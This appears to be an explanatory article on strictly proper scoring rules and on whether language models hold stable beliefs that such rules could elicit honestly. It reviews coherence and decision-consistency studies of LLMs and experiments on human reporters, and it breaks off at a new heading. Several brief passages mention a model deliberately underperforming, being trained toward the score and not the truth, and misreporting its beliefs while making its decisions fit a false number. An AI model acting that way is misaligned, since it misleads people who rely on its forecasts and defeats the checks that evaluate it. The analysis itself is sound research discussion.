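# Why strictly proper scoring does not guarantee that a model tracks the truth

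## What a strictly proper scoring rule guarantees

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by turning the stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. Meteorologists needed such formulas to grade rain forecasts, and according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the method also found uses in economics and psychology during the 1970s. AI developers now use scoring rules to test language models, the programs behind chatbots, and to train them to state their confidence in an answer.

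Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster who wants the highest expected score must report the probability they actually believe. What this theorem implies for an AI model is much less clear. Ideally, the model would track the truth, meaning its reports would follow the facts as closely as the available evidence allows, even on questions that nobody scores. The theorem only relates the model's reports to its beliefs, which may be far from the facts.

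### The rain forecast

The best-known rule came from a complaint about weather forecasting. Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters who know the grading formula may start "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. He wanted a formula that would give forecasters no reason to announce anything other than what they expected.

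Take a forecaster who must state tonight how likely it is to rain tomorrow. Let r be the report, the probability that the forecaster states. Let y be the outcome, which is 1 if the record shows rain and 0 if it does not. The Brier reward is

−(y − r)²

so a perfect forecast earns 0 and the worst possible forecast earns −1. With a plus sign the same quantity is the Brier loss. (Brier added up the squares for both classes, rain and no rain, so the figures in the 1950 paper run from 0 to 2 and are twice the size of today's.)

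Now let p be the forecaster's belief, the probability that the forecaster privately assigns to rain. Philosophers also call it a credence. By the forecaster's own lights, there is a chance p of rain and a reward of −(1 − r)², and a chance 1 − p of a dry day and a reward of −r². The expected reward is therefore

−[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²]

Multiplying out gives −[p − 2pr + r²]. Adding and subtracting p² inside the bracket turns this into

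−[p(1 − p) + (r − p)²]

The forecaster can choose only r, which appears only in the second term. That term is a square, so it is zero when r = p and positive for every other report. The honest report is therefore better than any other.

Suppose the forecaster's belief is 0.7. Reporting it honestly gives an expected reward of −(0.7 × 0.3), or −0.21. Reporting 0.9 to sound more decisive gives −(0.21 + 0.04), or −0.25. The 0.21 comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the weather, and no report can remove it. The 0.04 is the expected reward the forecaster gives up by misreporting. Under the Brier reward, a forecaster who believes p and reports r always gives up (r − p)².

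The same arithmetic works with frequencies in place of beliefs, as Brier's own example shows. Brier listed ten forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. On today's scale, a forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have had an average loss of 0.21. One who said 0.2 every time would have had an average loss of 0.22, which is higher by (0.2 − 0.3)², or 0.01. The actual forecasts varied from day to day and did far better than either, with an average loss of about 0.095. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

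### Rules that fail

The linear rule, an obvious way to pay for forecasts, is not strictly proper. It pays r if it rains and 1 − r if it does not, so the payment equals the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The expected payment is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), which increases with r whenever p is above one half. A forecaster who believes 0.7 therefore maximizes the expected payment by reporting that rain is certain. The table gives the expected reward of four reports under the linear rule, the Brier rule, and the logarithmic rule, which pays ln r if it rains and ln(1 − r) if it does not.

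| Report, when the belief is 0.7 | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The scores in the Brier and logarithmic columns are highest at the honest report, while those in the linear column keep rising past it. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard survey of the subject, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn that the linear score for continuous quantities such as temperature is also improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

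Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a higher expected reward than the honest one, but other reports may tie with it. A strictly proper rule excludes such ties. For example, a rule that gives a reward of 1 if the forecaster assigned the higher probability to what happened, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 has an expected reward of 0.7 for any report above 0.5, and so loses nothing by reporting 0.99. A fixed reward that ignores the forecast is also proper, because every report earns the same amount.

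Adjusting a strictly proper rule can also easily make it improper. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant keeps the rule strictly proper, as does adding an amount that does not depend on the report. But meteorologists often quote skill scores, which measure a forecaster's average score against that of a reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain. Gneiting and Raftery point out that these ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from gaming the ratio becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

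### The convex function underneath

The Brier and logarithmic rules look unrelated, but both come from one recipe, and the recipe yields every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event (apart from some technical conditions on infinite rewards). Choose a strictly convex function G on the probabilities from 0 to 1, that is, a curve that bends upward everywhere. Then pay

G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event happens, and G(r) − rG′(r) if it does not,

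where G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. Weighting the two payments by p and 1 − p gives the expected reward of a forecaster with belief p:

G(r) + G′(r)(p − r)

This is the equation of the line tangent to G at the report r, and the forecaster's expected reward is the height of that line at p. Because G is strictly convex, the line lies below the curve everywhere except at r. The expected reward is therefore G(p) if the forecaster honestly reports r = p, and less than G(p) otherwise.

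Conversely, every strictly proper rule gives a strictly convex function. For any fixed report, the expected reward is a straight line when plotted against the belief. Let G(p) be the height of the highest of these lines at belief p. G is convex because it is the maximum of a collection of straight lines, and it is strictly convex because, under strict propriety, each line reaches G only at its own report. In the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, Border calls the proof of the general version "surprisingly easy".

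The misreporting cost now has a picture. It is the vertical gap at p between the curve and the tangent drawn at r:

G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r)

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the Brier reward, G(p) = −p(1 − p), and the gap is (r − p)². In the running example, the tangent at 0.9 has height −0.09 and slope 0.8, so at 0.7 its height is −0.25, while the curve's is −0.21, a gap of 0.04. For the logarithmic reward, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another.

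Under every strictly proper rule, the best report is the forecaster's actual belief, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalize other reports. If the belief is 0.7, reporting either 0.5 or 0.9 instead raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.04. Under the logarithmic rule, the increase is about 0.08 for a report of 0.5, about 0.15 for 0.9, and infinite for a report of certainty.

A representation due to the statistician Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery also cover, explains the difference by how much weight each scoring rule gives to the decisions of different people who use the forecast. Suppose getting soaked is a loss of 1 and carrying an umbrella is a loss of q, where q varies from person to person. Each person should carry an umbrella when the probability of rain exceeds q. If the forecaster believes 0.7 but says 0.9, everyone whose q lies between those numbers carries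 an umbrella when they shouldn't, which by the forecaster's belief adds q − 0.7 to each person's expected loss. Adding up these extra losses with a weight of 2 for every q gives the Brier penalty of 0.04. Weighting each q by 1/(q(1 − q)), which counts people whose q is near 0 or 1 far more heavily, gives the logarithmic penalty of 0.15.

Under any smooth rule, a slightly dishonest report worsens the expected score very little, because the loss is the gap between a curve and its tangent, which grows slowly near the point where they touch. For example, reporting 0.72 when the belief is 0.7 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0004. The honest report is still the unique best one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum margin over the others.

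### Who proved what

Textbooks usually credit Brier with the first strictly proper rule, though Border finds Brier's argument hard to follow. The logarithmic rule goes back to Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), which offered it as a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately. The representation of proper scoring rules by convex functions appeared without proof in a short 1956 paper by John McCarthy. Hendrickson and Buehler generalized the result using convex analysis in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971). Leonard Savage published an influential treatment the same year, and Gneiting and Raftery later made Savage's version rigorous.

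In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the 1956 paper as a problem about paying a weatherman. The client wants to hear the weatherman's actual subjective probabilities, and the payment depends on the probabilities he assigned and the weather that followed. McCarthy added that the mathematician Andrew Gleason had found an error affecting the case of just two possible weathers, but that he himself never understood exactly what was at issue. A weatherman's forecast does not change whether it rains, and the proof relies on this when it holds p fixed while r varies. The theorem therefore does not cover forecasts that can alter the events they describe.

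McCarthy's weatherman could also run experiments, at a cost, before making the forecast. Convexity also gives the forecaster a reason to run them. Suppose a look at the radar would move a belief of 0.7 either to 0.95, with probability two thirds, or to 0.2, with probability one third. Under the Brier rule, an honest forecaster's expected reward is −0.21 without the look and −0.085 with it, so looking is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.125 in the same units. Strictly proper rules therefore reward forecasters for gathering information, but the reward need not match what the information is worth to the client. McCarthy found that the client must in effect sell the weatherman the business, along with a fair side bet on the weather, to make the weatherman run the experiments the client would have run.

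### Honest, truthful and calibrated

In the proof, p is the forecaster's belief, which need not be accurate. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, but it rains on only three in ten days like this one. Honest reports of 0.7 will then average −0.37, while dishonest reports of 0.3 would average −0.21. The theorem still holds because it concerns the reward the forecaster expects, and a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a lower reward for reporting 0.3.

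Three words that are close to synonyms in everyday speech need separating at this point. A report is honest if it equals the forecaster's belief. A statement is truthful if it agrees with the facts, whatever the speaker believes. Forecasts are calibrated if events that received a probability of r happen in a share r of cases, which is a property of a long run of forecasts and never of a single one. Any of the three can occur without the others:

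- **Honest only.** A forecaster trusts a broken barometer, sincerely puts the chance of rain at 90 percent every day for a month, and tells a neighbour each evening that it will rain tomorrow. The month is completely dry.
- **Truthful only.** A forecaster who expects sunshine announces certain rain, to keep a favourite beach empty, and on this occasion it does rain. Over the summer, rain follows one in five of these announcements.
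- **Calibrated only.** A forecaster can tell from the radar, almost without error, which days will be wet. The forecaster reports 30 percent every day regardless and claims that the radar shows nothing useful. It rains on 30 percent of days.

Strict propriety concerns only whether forecasters report what they believe. Calibration also depends on what happens; Gneiting and Raftery describe it as a joint property of the forecasts and the events. Brier's paper includes an early calibration check of 85 rain forecasts. When the stated probability was below 20 percent, it rained in 7 percent of cases, which is about right. When the stated probability was 80 percent or more, it rained in only half, though the forecasters may well have believed the probabilities they gave.

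### From the fact to the training

For a forecaster's score to say anything about the world, a whole chain has to hold:

fact → evidence → belief → report → recorded outcome → score → training

In the rain example, the fact is whether rain falls on the town tomorrow, and the evidence is tonight's radar and pressure readings. The forecaster forms a belief from the evidence and issues a report. The next day somebody reads a gauge and records the outcome, which is the y in the formula. This record can differ from the fact if the gauge is blocked. The formula combines the report and the record into a score, which then affects later forecasts. A human forecaster receives a bonus or a reprimand. For an AI model, the usual counterpart is reinforcement learning, which is training that makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward.

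Strict propriety concerns one link in this chain, the step from belief to report, and it secures that link only for a certain kind of forecaster. Border's notes state the condition openly: the expert cares only about the expected score. Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist who studies experts with a stake in the decisions that follow from their forecasts, likewise observes that the usual theory assumes experts who gain only from the quality of their predictions. For a weatherman on a bonus scheme this may be a fair approximation. Applying the theorem to an AI model leaves four gaps:

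- The theorem presupposes a forecaster that has a definite belief and wants nothing but the score, and a model may fit neither description.
- Training may optimize a model for the score and not for the truth.
- A model may underperform on purpose.
- Forecasts that carry little information, or that come from a self-deceived forecaster, can still earn acceptable scores.

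## Whether a language model has a belief to report

The proof that honest reporting gives the best expected score treats the belief p as a fixed number and varies only the report r. This is a mild idealization for a weather forecaster. A forecaster who puts rain at 70 percent will usually put a dry day at about 30 percent, give much the same answer when a colleague words the question differently, and take an umbrella. A language model also prints a number when a user asks for a probability, but that number might be only the text most likely to follow that particular question. In that case the model has no belief p for r to equal, so it cannot follow an instruction to report its belief.

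To count as the model's belief p, a quantity has to stay the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Otherwise the honest report would depend on the wording. The quantity also has to obey the axioms of probability, because the expected score uses p and 1 − p as the chances of the two outcomes, and it has to guide what the model does. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed a similar list for language models, which *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarizes as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Honesty does not require accuracy, but it does seem to require the other three.

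### Sixty percent for both sides

Suppose a user asks a model how likely it is that A is true, asks in another conversation how likely it is that A is false, and gets 0.6 both times. If A is true, the Brier loss is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 on the first question and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 on the second, for a total of 0.52. If A is false, the two losses swap and the total is the same. Answering 0.5 to both questions would have given a lower total loss, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, whether A is true or false.

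A set of forecasts is coherent if some probability distribution fits all of them, and one set dominates another if it scores better in every possible case. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that under any continuous, strictly proper rule, with scores added up over the questions, every incoherent set is dominated by some coherent set, and no coherent set is dominated. In their example, an event E cannot happen without F, as rain tomorrow morning cannot happen without rain tomorrow. Forecasting 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F is incoherent, because E cannot be more likely than F. The coherent forecasts of 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F have a lower total Brier loss if both events happen (0.17 against 0.205), if only F happens (0.37 against 1.105) and if neither happens (1.17 against 1.205).

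The proof treats the model's two answers about A as a point in a square. The true corner is (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if it is false, and the coherent answers are the points on the straight line between these corners. The total Brier loss is the squared distance from the model's point to the true corner. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). Moving between them is a step at right angles to the line, so by Pythagoras it reduces the squared distance to both corners by the same 0.02. In general, if the two answers sum to 1 + d, moving to the nearest point on the line reduces the loss by d²/2 whether or not A is true. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace the squared distance with the Bregman divergence that gives the expected loss that misreporting adds under the rule. Bruno de Finetti had already found the result for the squared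 score. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, notes a later extension to rules that do not simply add up scores, and weakens the continuity condition as far as possible.

A model could use this theorem to improve its score, but not to find out what it believes. The first answer suggests a belief of 0.6 in A and the second a belief of 0.4. The improved answer of 0.5 matches neither, and any other coherent pair that puts A between about 0.491 and 0.509 also scores better than the original.

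Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, study how to find the coherent forecast nearest to an incoherent one, which depends on the scoring rule used to measure distance. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to A and 0.5 to not-A. The nearest coherent probability for A is 0.7 under the Brier rule and 0.75 under the logarithmic rule. Under the Brier rule, 0.75 does not even dominate the original answers, because if A is false its loss is 1.125 and theirs is 1.06. If the model had a definite probability for A, reporting it would be best under every strictly proper rule. Here the recommended report changes with the scoring rule, so it can hardly be something the model already believed. Hess and Levine suspect that a model's beliefs, "when they exist", come from a bundle of internal heuristics that sometimes conflict, and they allow that a badly incoherent model may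 have no belief about the claims in question.

### Three candidates for p

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability it assigns to "yes" after "Is A true?" is an obvious candidate for its belief in A. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) takes this approach, treating the model's predictive distribution as its internal belief state.

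A token probability is a forecast about text. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) imagines a training corpus by two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. Suppose each writes in their own recognizable style 70 percent of the time and in the other's style the rest of the time. A perfect predictor of this corpus will assign a probability of 0.7 to an assertion of the claim when the question is in the first author's style, and 0.3 when it is in the second's. More data would not reconcile these numbers, because both are correct predictions of what comes next. Standard next-token training minimizes logarithmic loss, which is strictly proper, so a model may achieve the best possible score and still have no stable probability for the claim.

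The second candidate is the number the model writes when a user asks for one. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) classes these numbers as a separate channel from the token probabilities, and the two often disagree. If the model answers in words, converting between words and numbers can add another error. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn eleven expressions of probability into numbers. The models put "possible" at about 51 percent on average, against about 37 percent in human studies. When models turned numbers into words and back, most recovered something close to the original number, but a few did no better than chance.

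The remaining candidate is a latent belief, which no single answer reveals. A researcher asks the model many questions about the same case, gives it related choices, and finds the single number that best predicts all the responses. Economists similarly infer what shoppers want from what they buy.

### Testing the answers against each other

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested two systems against the axioms: Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model run without its reasoning mode. Each of 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. For each label, they asked whether it was correct and, separately, whether it was not. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should sum to one. For Qwen, they recorded both the token probability of "yes" and the number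 the model stated.

| System and readout | Average distance from a sum of 1 | Average sum | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, token probability | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated number | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |

Qwen's two readouts err in opposite directions, so what Qwen "believes" depends on which one is used. The token probabilities were worst for the label "entailment", which means that one sentence follows from another. On average, Qwen gave a probability of 0.11 to the statement that this label applied and 0.42 to the statement that it did not, so its implied belief in entailment was 0.11 by the first question and 0.58 by the second. Jev did better but was still incoherent. Its errors were about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce, and its probabilities for the three labels summed to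 1.14 on average, rather than 1.

Such failures are not universal. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed almost exactly to one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models are mostly coherent within a single dialogue, but that beliefs elicited in different conversations still often violate the probability axioms. Coherence within one dialogue may not show that the model has a belief to report, because its earlier answer is in its context and it can subtract that answer from one without any prior belief about the claim.

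A model can also give coherent answers without knowing whether they are true. As Li and colleagues point out, a system that answered 1/3 to every question about a single label and 2/3 to every question about its negation would pass all their checks without reading the item. Dragonevskiy ran into this problem when training small models against an opponent that searched for incoherent answers. The training cut the incoherence between claims and their negations about a hundredfold, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers until the training also rewarded calibration. In a model with 7 billion parameters, near-zero incoherence went along with near-maximal confidence on most items, and a model that gives 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation is perfectly coherent however little it knows.

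### Testing the answers against decisions

A belief should also show up in what the model does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30 percent for two patients but diagnoses only one of them. If, across many such pairs, the diagnosed patients are ill more often, the model's decisions use information that its stated probabilities leave out. If the stated probability were the model's whole belief about a patient, then once we knew that probability, the decision would not help us predict whether the patient is ill.

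This test requires no assumption about the model's particular preferences, which is a great advantage over rewarding it by a scoring rule. It covers any agent whose choices roughly follow some set of preferences, even with a good deal of randomness. The researchers applied it to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions.

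All 16 combinations of model and task failed, but by different amounts. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15 percent for Llama and 5 to 6 percent for the other three models. For two of those three, the average was not clearly different from zero. Choices mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did so in nine combinations and clearly moved the wrong way in only one, Llama on fever.

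Yamin and colleagues also told the models that squared error would determine their score, as it does under the Brier rule. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed about as much as they do when one repeats the question, while Llama's changed considerably more. One would expect stable answers from a model that was already reporting a belief, but also from one that ignores the sentence about scoring.

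In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for the latent belief directly by testing nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case they collected 16 responses: a numerical probability, two coarser judgments of likelihood and 13 yes-or-no decisions. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets, which presented the same probability threshold in different ways. For example, a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not is worth taking above a probability of one third. The same threshold applies if missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or if the instructions name one third as the cutoff.

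The statistical model assumes that all 16 responses to a case depend on a single number, with some noise, and that a higher number makes a "yes" more likely. The researchers inferred this number from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The stated probability alone achieved over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other responses. For weak models, it achieved much less, and the inferred belief also predicted their choices less well. Weak models also tended to require a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models.

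This result is partly circular, because Smolin and Wilder use the stated probability to set the scale of the latent belief. If a model always stated half its real estimate, the inferred belief would be halved too, but would still put the cases in the right order. The matched decisions are a partial check. A model that stated half its real estimates but acted on the full ones would start saying yes at a stated probability of one sixth when the instructions implied a threshold of one third. Of the three models that the researchers plotted in detail, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds.

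Even a well-behaved belief may belong to a single conversation rather than to the model. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. Differences between the passages accounted for about half the variation in the answers. The p in the scoring theorem would then have to be the model's belief in one conversation, after its reasoning, and the model could honestly report a different probability in another.

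### Beliefs that are a range

A forecaster can be consistent without having a single probability p. With little data, they might say only that the chance of rain is between 50 and 70 percent. The usual propriety results do not carry over directly to such imprecise beliefs. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no scoring rule can make reporting the true range do at least as well as any other report for every probability in the range, and better for at least one. It also proves that a rule which allows ties at every probability in the range must give every report the same score.

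A forecaster with no idea of the chance of rain must not score worse for reporting "anywhere from 0 to 1", even if rain is certain or impossible. That report must therefore score at least as well as any other, whether or not it rains. But a forecaster whose range is 0.5 to 0.7 must not score worse for reporting that narrower range, so the two reports must score the same. Asking for a single number does not solve the problem, because the best number depends on the chance of rain, and the forecaster has no view on where in the range that chance lies.

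Singh and colleagues get around this by involving the person who will use the forecast. The user can tell the forecaster how they will turn a range into a decision, for instance by averaging or by preparing for the worst case. The forecaster then has something definite to maximize, but different ranges can still tie. The ties disappear if the user picks the method at random after the report, from a distribution that the forecaster knows in advance.

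It is hard to say whether language models have beliefs of this kind. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) represents a model's uncertainty with sets of distributions. But when a model's answers scatter between 0.5 and 0.7, it could equally have a definite belief that it reports with noise. Smolin and Wilder described each case with two latent numbers, which could in principle have captured the ends of a range, but this did not detectably improve their predictions. That is mild evidence for a single number, at least in their three domains.

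### Whether any of this is belief

On an optimistic reading, models are acquiring credences as they improve. In Smolin and Wilder's study, coherence rises with general capability, and the strongest models in Yamin and colleagues' study leave fairly little out of their stated probabilities. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models violated the logical and probabilistic axioms less often than smaller ones. Some philosophers would consider this kind of evidence enough for belief. Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a similar but moderate position, which accepts attributing mental states to language models as long as those states are metaphysically undemanding.

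Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that a model believes anything. Their tests cover single decisions with a yes-or-no unknown, and good behaviour there may not extend to long tasks. Consistent answers also do not prove that the state behind them is stable. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) examines this with a game of twenty questions, in which the model must secretly choose an object and stick to it. The study distinguishes a model that contradicts its earlier answers from one whose internal choice changes to another object while all its answers remain consistent.

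The scoring theorem requires only the undemanding sense of belief, in which p is a number that functions as a belief. The evidence that models have beliefs in this sense is reasonably good for the best models in the domains researchers have tested, but poor for weaker models and for answers from separate conversations. It is weaker evidence that models report their beliefs honestly. Yamin and colleagues say that passing their tests is closer to failing to falsify a reported belief than to proving that the model holds it, and that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while misreporting on purpose. Such an agent would only have to make its decisions fit the false number.

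## Reporters who gain from more than the score

Even a forecaster with a clear and coherent belief p may do better by misreporting it if they want something other than the highest expected score. They may dislike risk, want the forecast to lead to a particular decision, or care only about finishing first. The report that best serves such a goal is usually not p.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

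Suppose a forecaster earns 1 − (y − r)² dollars, which is the Brier reward plus a dollar, and believes that the chance of rain is 0.8. An honest report pays $0.96 if it rains and $0.36 if it does not, or $0.84 on average. Many people would accept a slightly lower average in return for a smaller gap between the good outcome and the bad one. Economists represent this preference by a utility function that rises more and more slowly with money, such as the square root. The forecaster then maximizes

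0.8 √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2 √(1 − r²)

which peaks at a report of about 0.74. Compared with honesty, this report lowers the average payment by less than half a cent and raises the payment on a dry day by about ten cents. The square root need not describe anybody's feelings. If a developer trained a model on the square root of this score, 0.74 would again be the best report for a belief of 0.8.

*Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences* (Chambers, Healy and Lambert, 2019) characterizes the best report for any continuous, strictly proper rule and a very wide class of preferences. The theorem treats a report as a list of prices in an imaginary market, where one kind of ticket pays $1 if it rains and another pays $1 if it stays dry. A report of r sets the price of a rain ticket at r and the price of a dry ticket at 1 − r. It also sets the forecaster's budget, which equals what an honest forecaster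 with belief r would expect to earn from the scoring rule. The best report is the one whose prices and budget would be worth least to the forecaster.

The scoring rule attaches a pair of payments to the forecaster's best report, one for rain and one for dry weather. Because the rule is proper, the forecaster could afford that pair in the market belonging to any other report, so every other market is worth at least as much to them as the pair. In the best report's own market, they can buy nothing better than the pair, so that market is worth no more to them than any other.

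A risk-neutral forecaster with a belief of 0.8 would bet without limit at any price other than 0.8. Every other market is therefore infinitely valuable to them, so the minimum is at the honest report of 0.8. A very cautious forecaster hardly bets at any price, so only the size of the budget matters. Under the rule above, the budget is smallest at r = 0.5, where the payment is $0.75 whatever the weather. Somebody who cares only about the worst case therefore reports 0.5, regardless of their belief. Most risk-averse people report something between 0.5 and their belief.

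An observer who knows the forecaster's utility function can recover the forecaster's belief from the report. With square-root utility, the observer multiplies each reported probability by the square root of its payment, and the ratio of the two results gives the odds the forecaster believed. Here 0.74 × √0.93 is about four times 0.26 × √0.46, so the belief was 0.8.

Larger payments increase the distortion for a forecaster with exponential utility, whose attitude to a given gamble does not depend on wealth. Under a logarithmic rule with suitably high stakes, this forecaster reports the square root of the odds they believe in, so they report two thirds when they believe 0.8 (odds of four to one). If the payments were a tenth as large, they would report about 0.78. With square-root utility, multiplying all the payments by ten does not change the report, but adding a flat $9 to each would move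 it from 0.74 to about 0.795. Chambers and colleagues also show that, among rules that penalize a risk-neutral misreporter at a given minimum rate, quadratic rules like Brier's have the smallest worst-case distortion. They estimate that in a typical experiment paying up to $10, risk aversion should shift a report by at most about 10 percent of the true probability.

Another approach is to change the payments. If the forecaster's utility is the square root of money, paying the square of a proper score makes their utility equal to the score, so honesty is again the best strategy. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes all the rules that make honesty the best strategy for a forecaster with exponential utility and a known degree of risk aversion θ. One of them pays −ln(1 + (y − r)²)/θ, which gives the forecaster a utility of −1 − (y − r)², the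 Brier reward minus 1.

Designing such a rule requires knowing θ. Liu and Saona also identify the rules that make honesty optimal for every θ at once. Except at reports of complete certainty, each of these rules either ignores the report or pays one fixed amount if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a lower fixed amount if it does not. The report can therefore reveal at most whether the belief is above or below one half.

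Encouraging research can also conflict with encouraging honest reports. Liu and Saona look for the rule with payments between 0 and 1 that gives a risk-averse forecaster the strongest reason to acquire information. One such rule pays the same for every report on the same side of the forecaster's starting belief, so the forecaster has no reason to reveal how far the research moved that belief.

### What people do when they see the incentives

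*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) describes paying reporters in lottery tickets, so that the score determines their chance of winning a fixed prize. With only two possible payments, anyone who wants the best chance of the larger one should report honestly, however cautious they are. Many experimental economists adopted the method because it should work without their having to know anyone's attitude to risk.

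Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a strictly proper scoring rule on a question with a known answer. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked either a red or a blue urn. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw the chance that it would pick the red one, for example three in ten, and then had to report that chance. A student who answered q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. All the students read that an accurate answer would give them the best chance of winning, but groups of about 60 differed in how much else they knew about the payment.

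| What the students knew about the payment | False reports | False reports when the stated chance was not 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| The chance of winning for each answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Explaining the incentives thus roughly doubled the share of false reports. Half of the students without the figures gave the correct number in all ten rounds, compared with 15 percent of those who saw them. A fourth group started without the figures but learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had given them. The share of false reports in this group rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

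The false reports of students who saw the figures leaned towards 50 percent, and the payments may explain why. If the chance of red is 0.8, an honest answer wins 96 percent of the time when the urn is red and 36 percent of the time when it is blue. An answer of 0.7 changes these chances to 91 and 51 percent. Giving up five points to gain fifteen looks attractive to someone who forgets that red is four times as likely, and it lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84 to 83 percent. One student explained sticking to 50 percent because "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways".

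The calculator removed the lean towards the middle, so arithmetic explained part of the misreporting, but false reports were still much more common than in the group that had seen no figures. Risk aversion does not seem to be the cause, because the students' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who misreported. In a further test, the researchers asked people to choose among the pairs of winning chances without mentioning beliefs, and a large majority failed to choose the best pair.

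Such distortions can change what a study concludes. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men's greater confidence helped explain why they entered tournaments more often than women. They found the same confidence gap when participants were not shown the payment figures, but the gap disappeared from the reported beliefs when participants were shown them.

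Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the middle. In a later review for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Danz and his original co-authors conclude that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs generally discourage truthful reports. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, tested several of these methods online against simply asking people what they believed, and found that the elaborate methods did not always produce better data.

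Incentives can still help. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper rules did better than improper ones, and in which paying for accuracy did better than not paying. The group that did best in their own study was also working for the $8 prize, and knew that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning it. But when a false report lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point, people may well care more about some other feature of the payments.

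### A bonus for a high report

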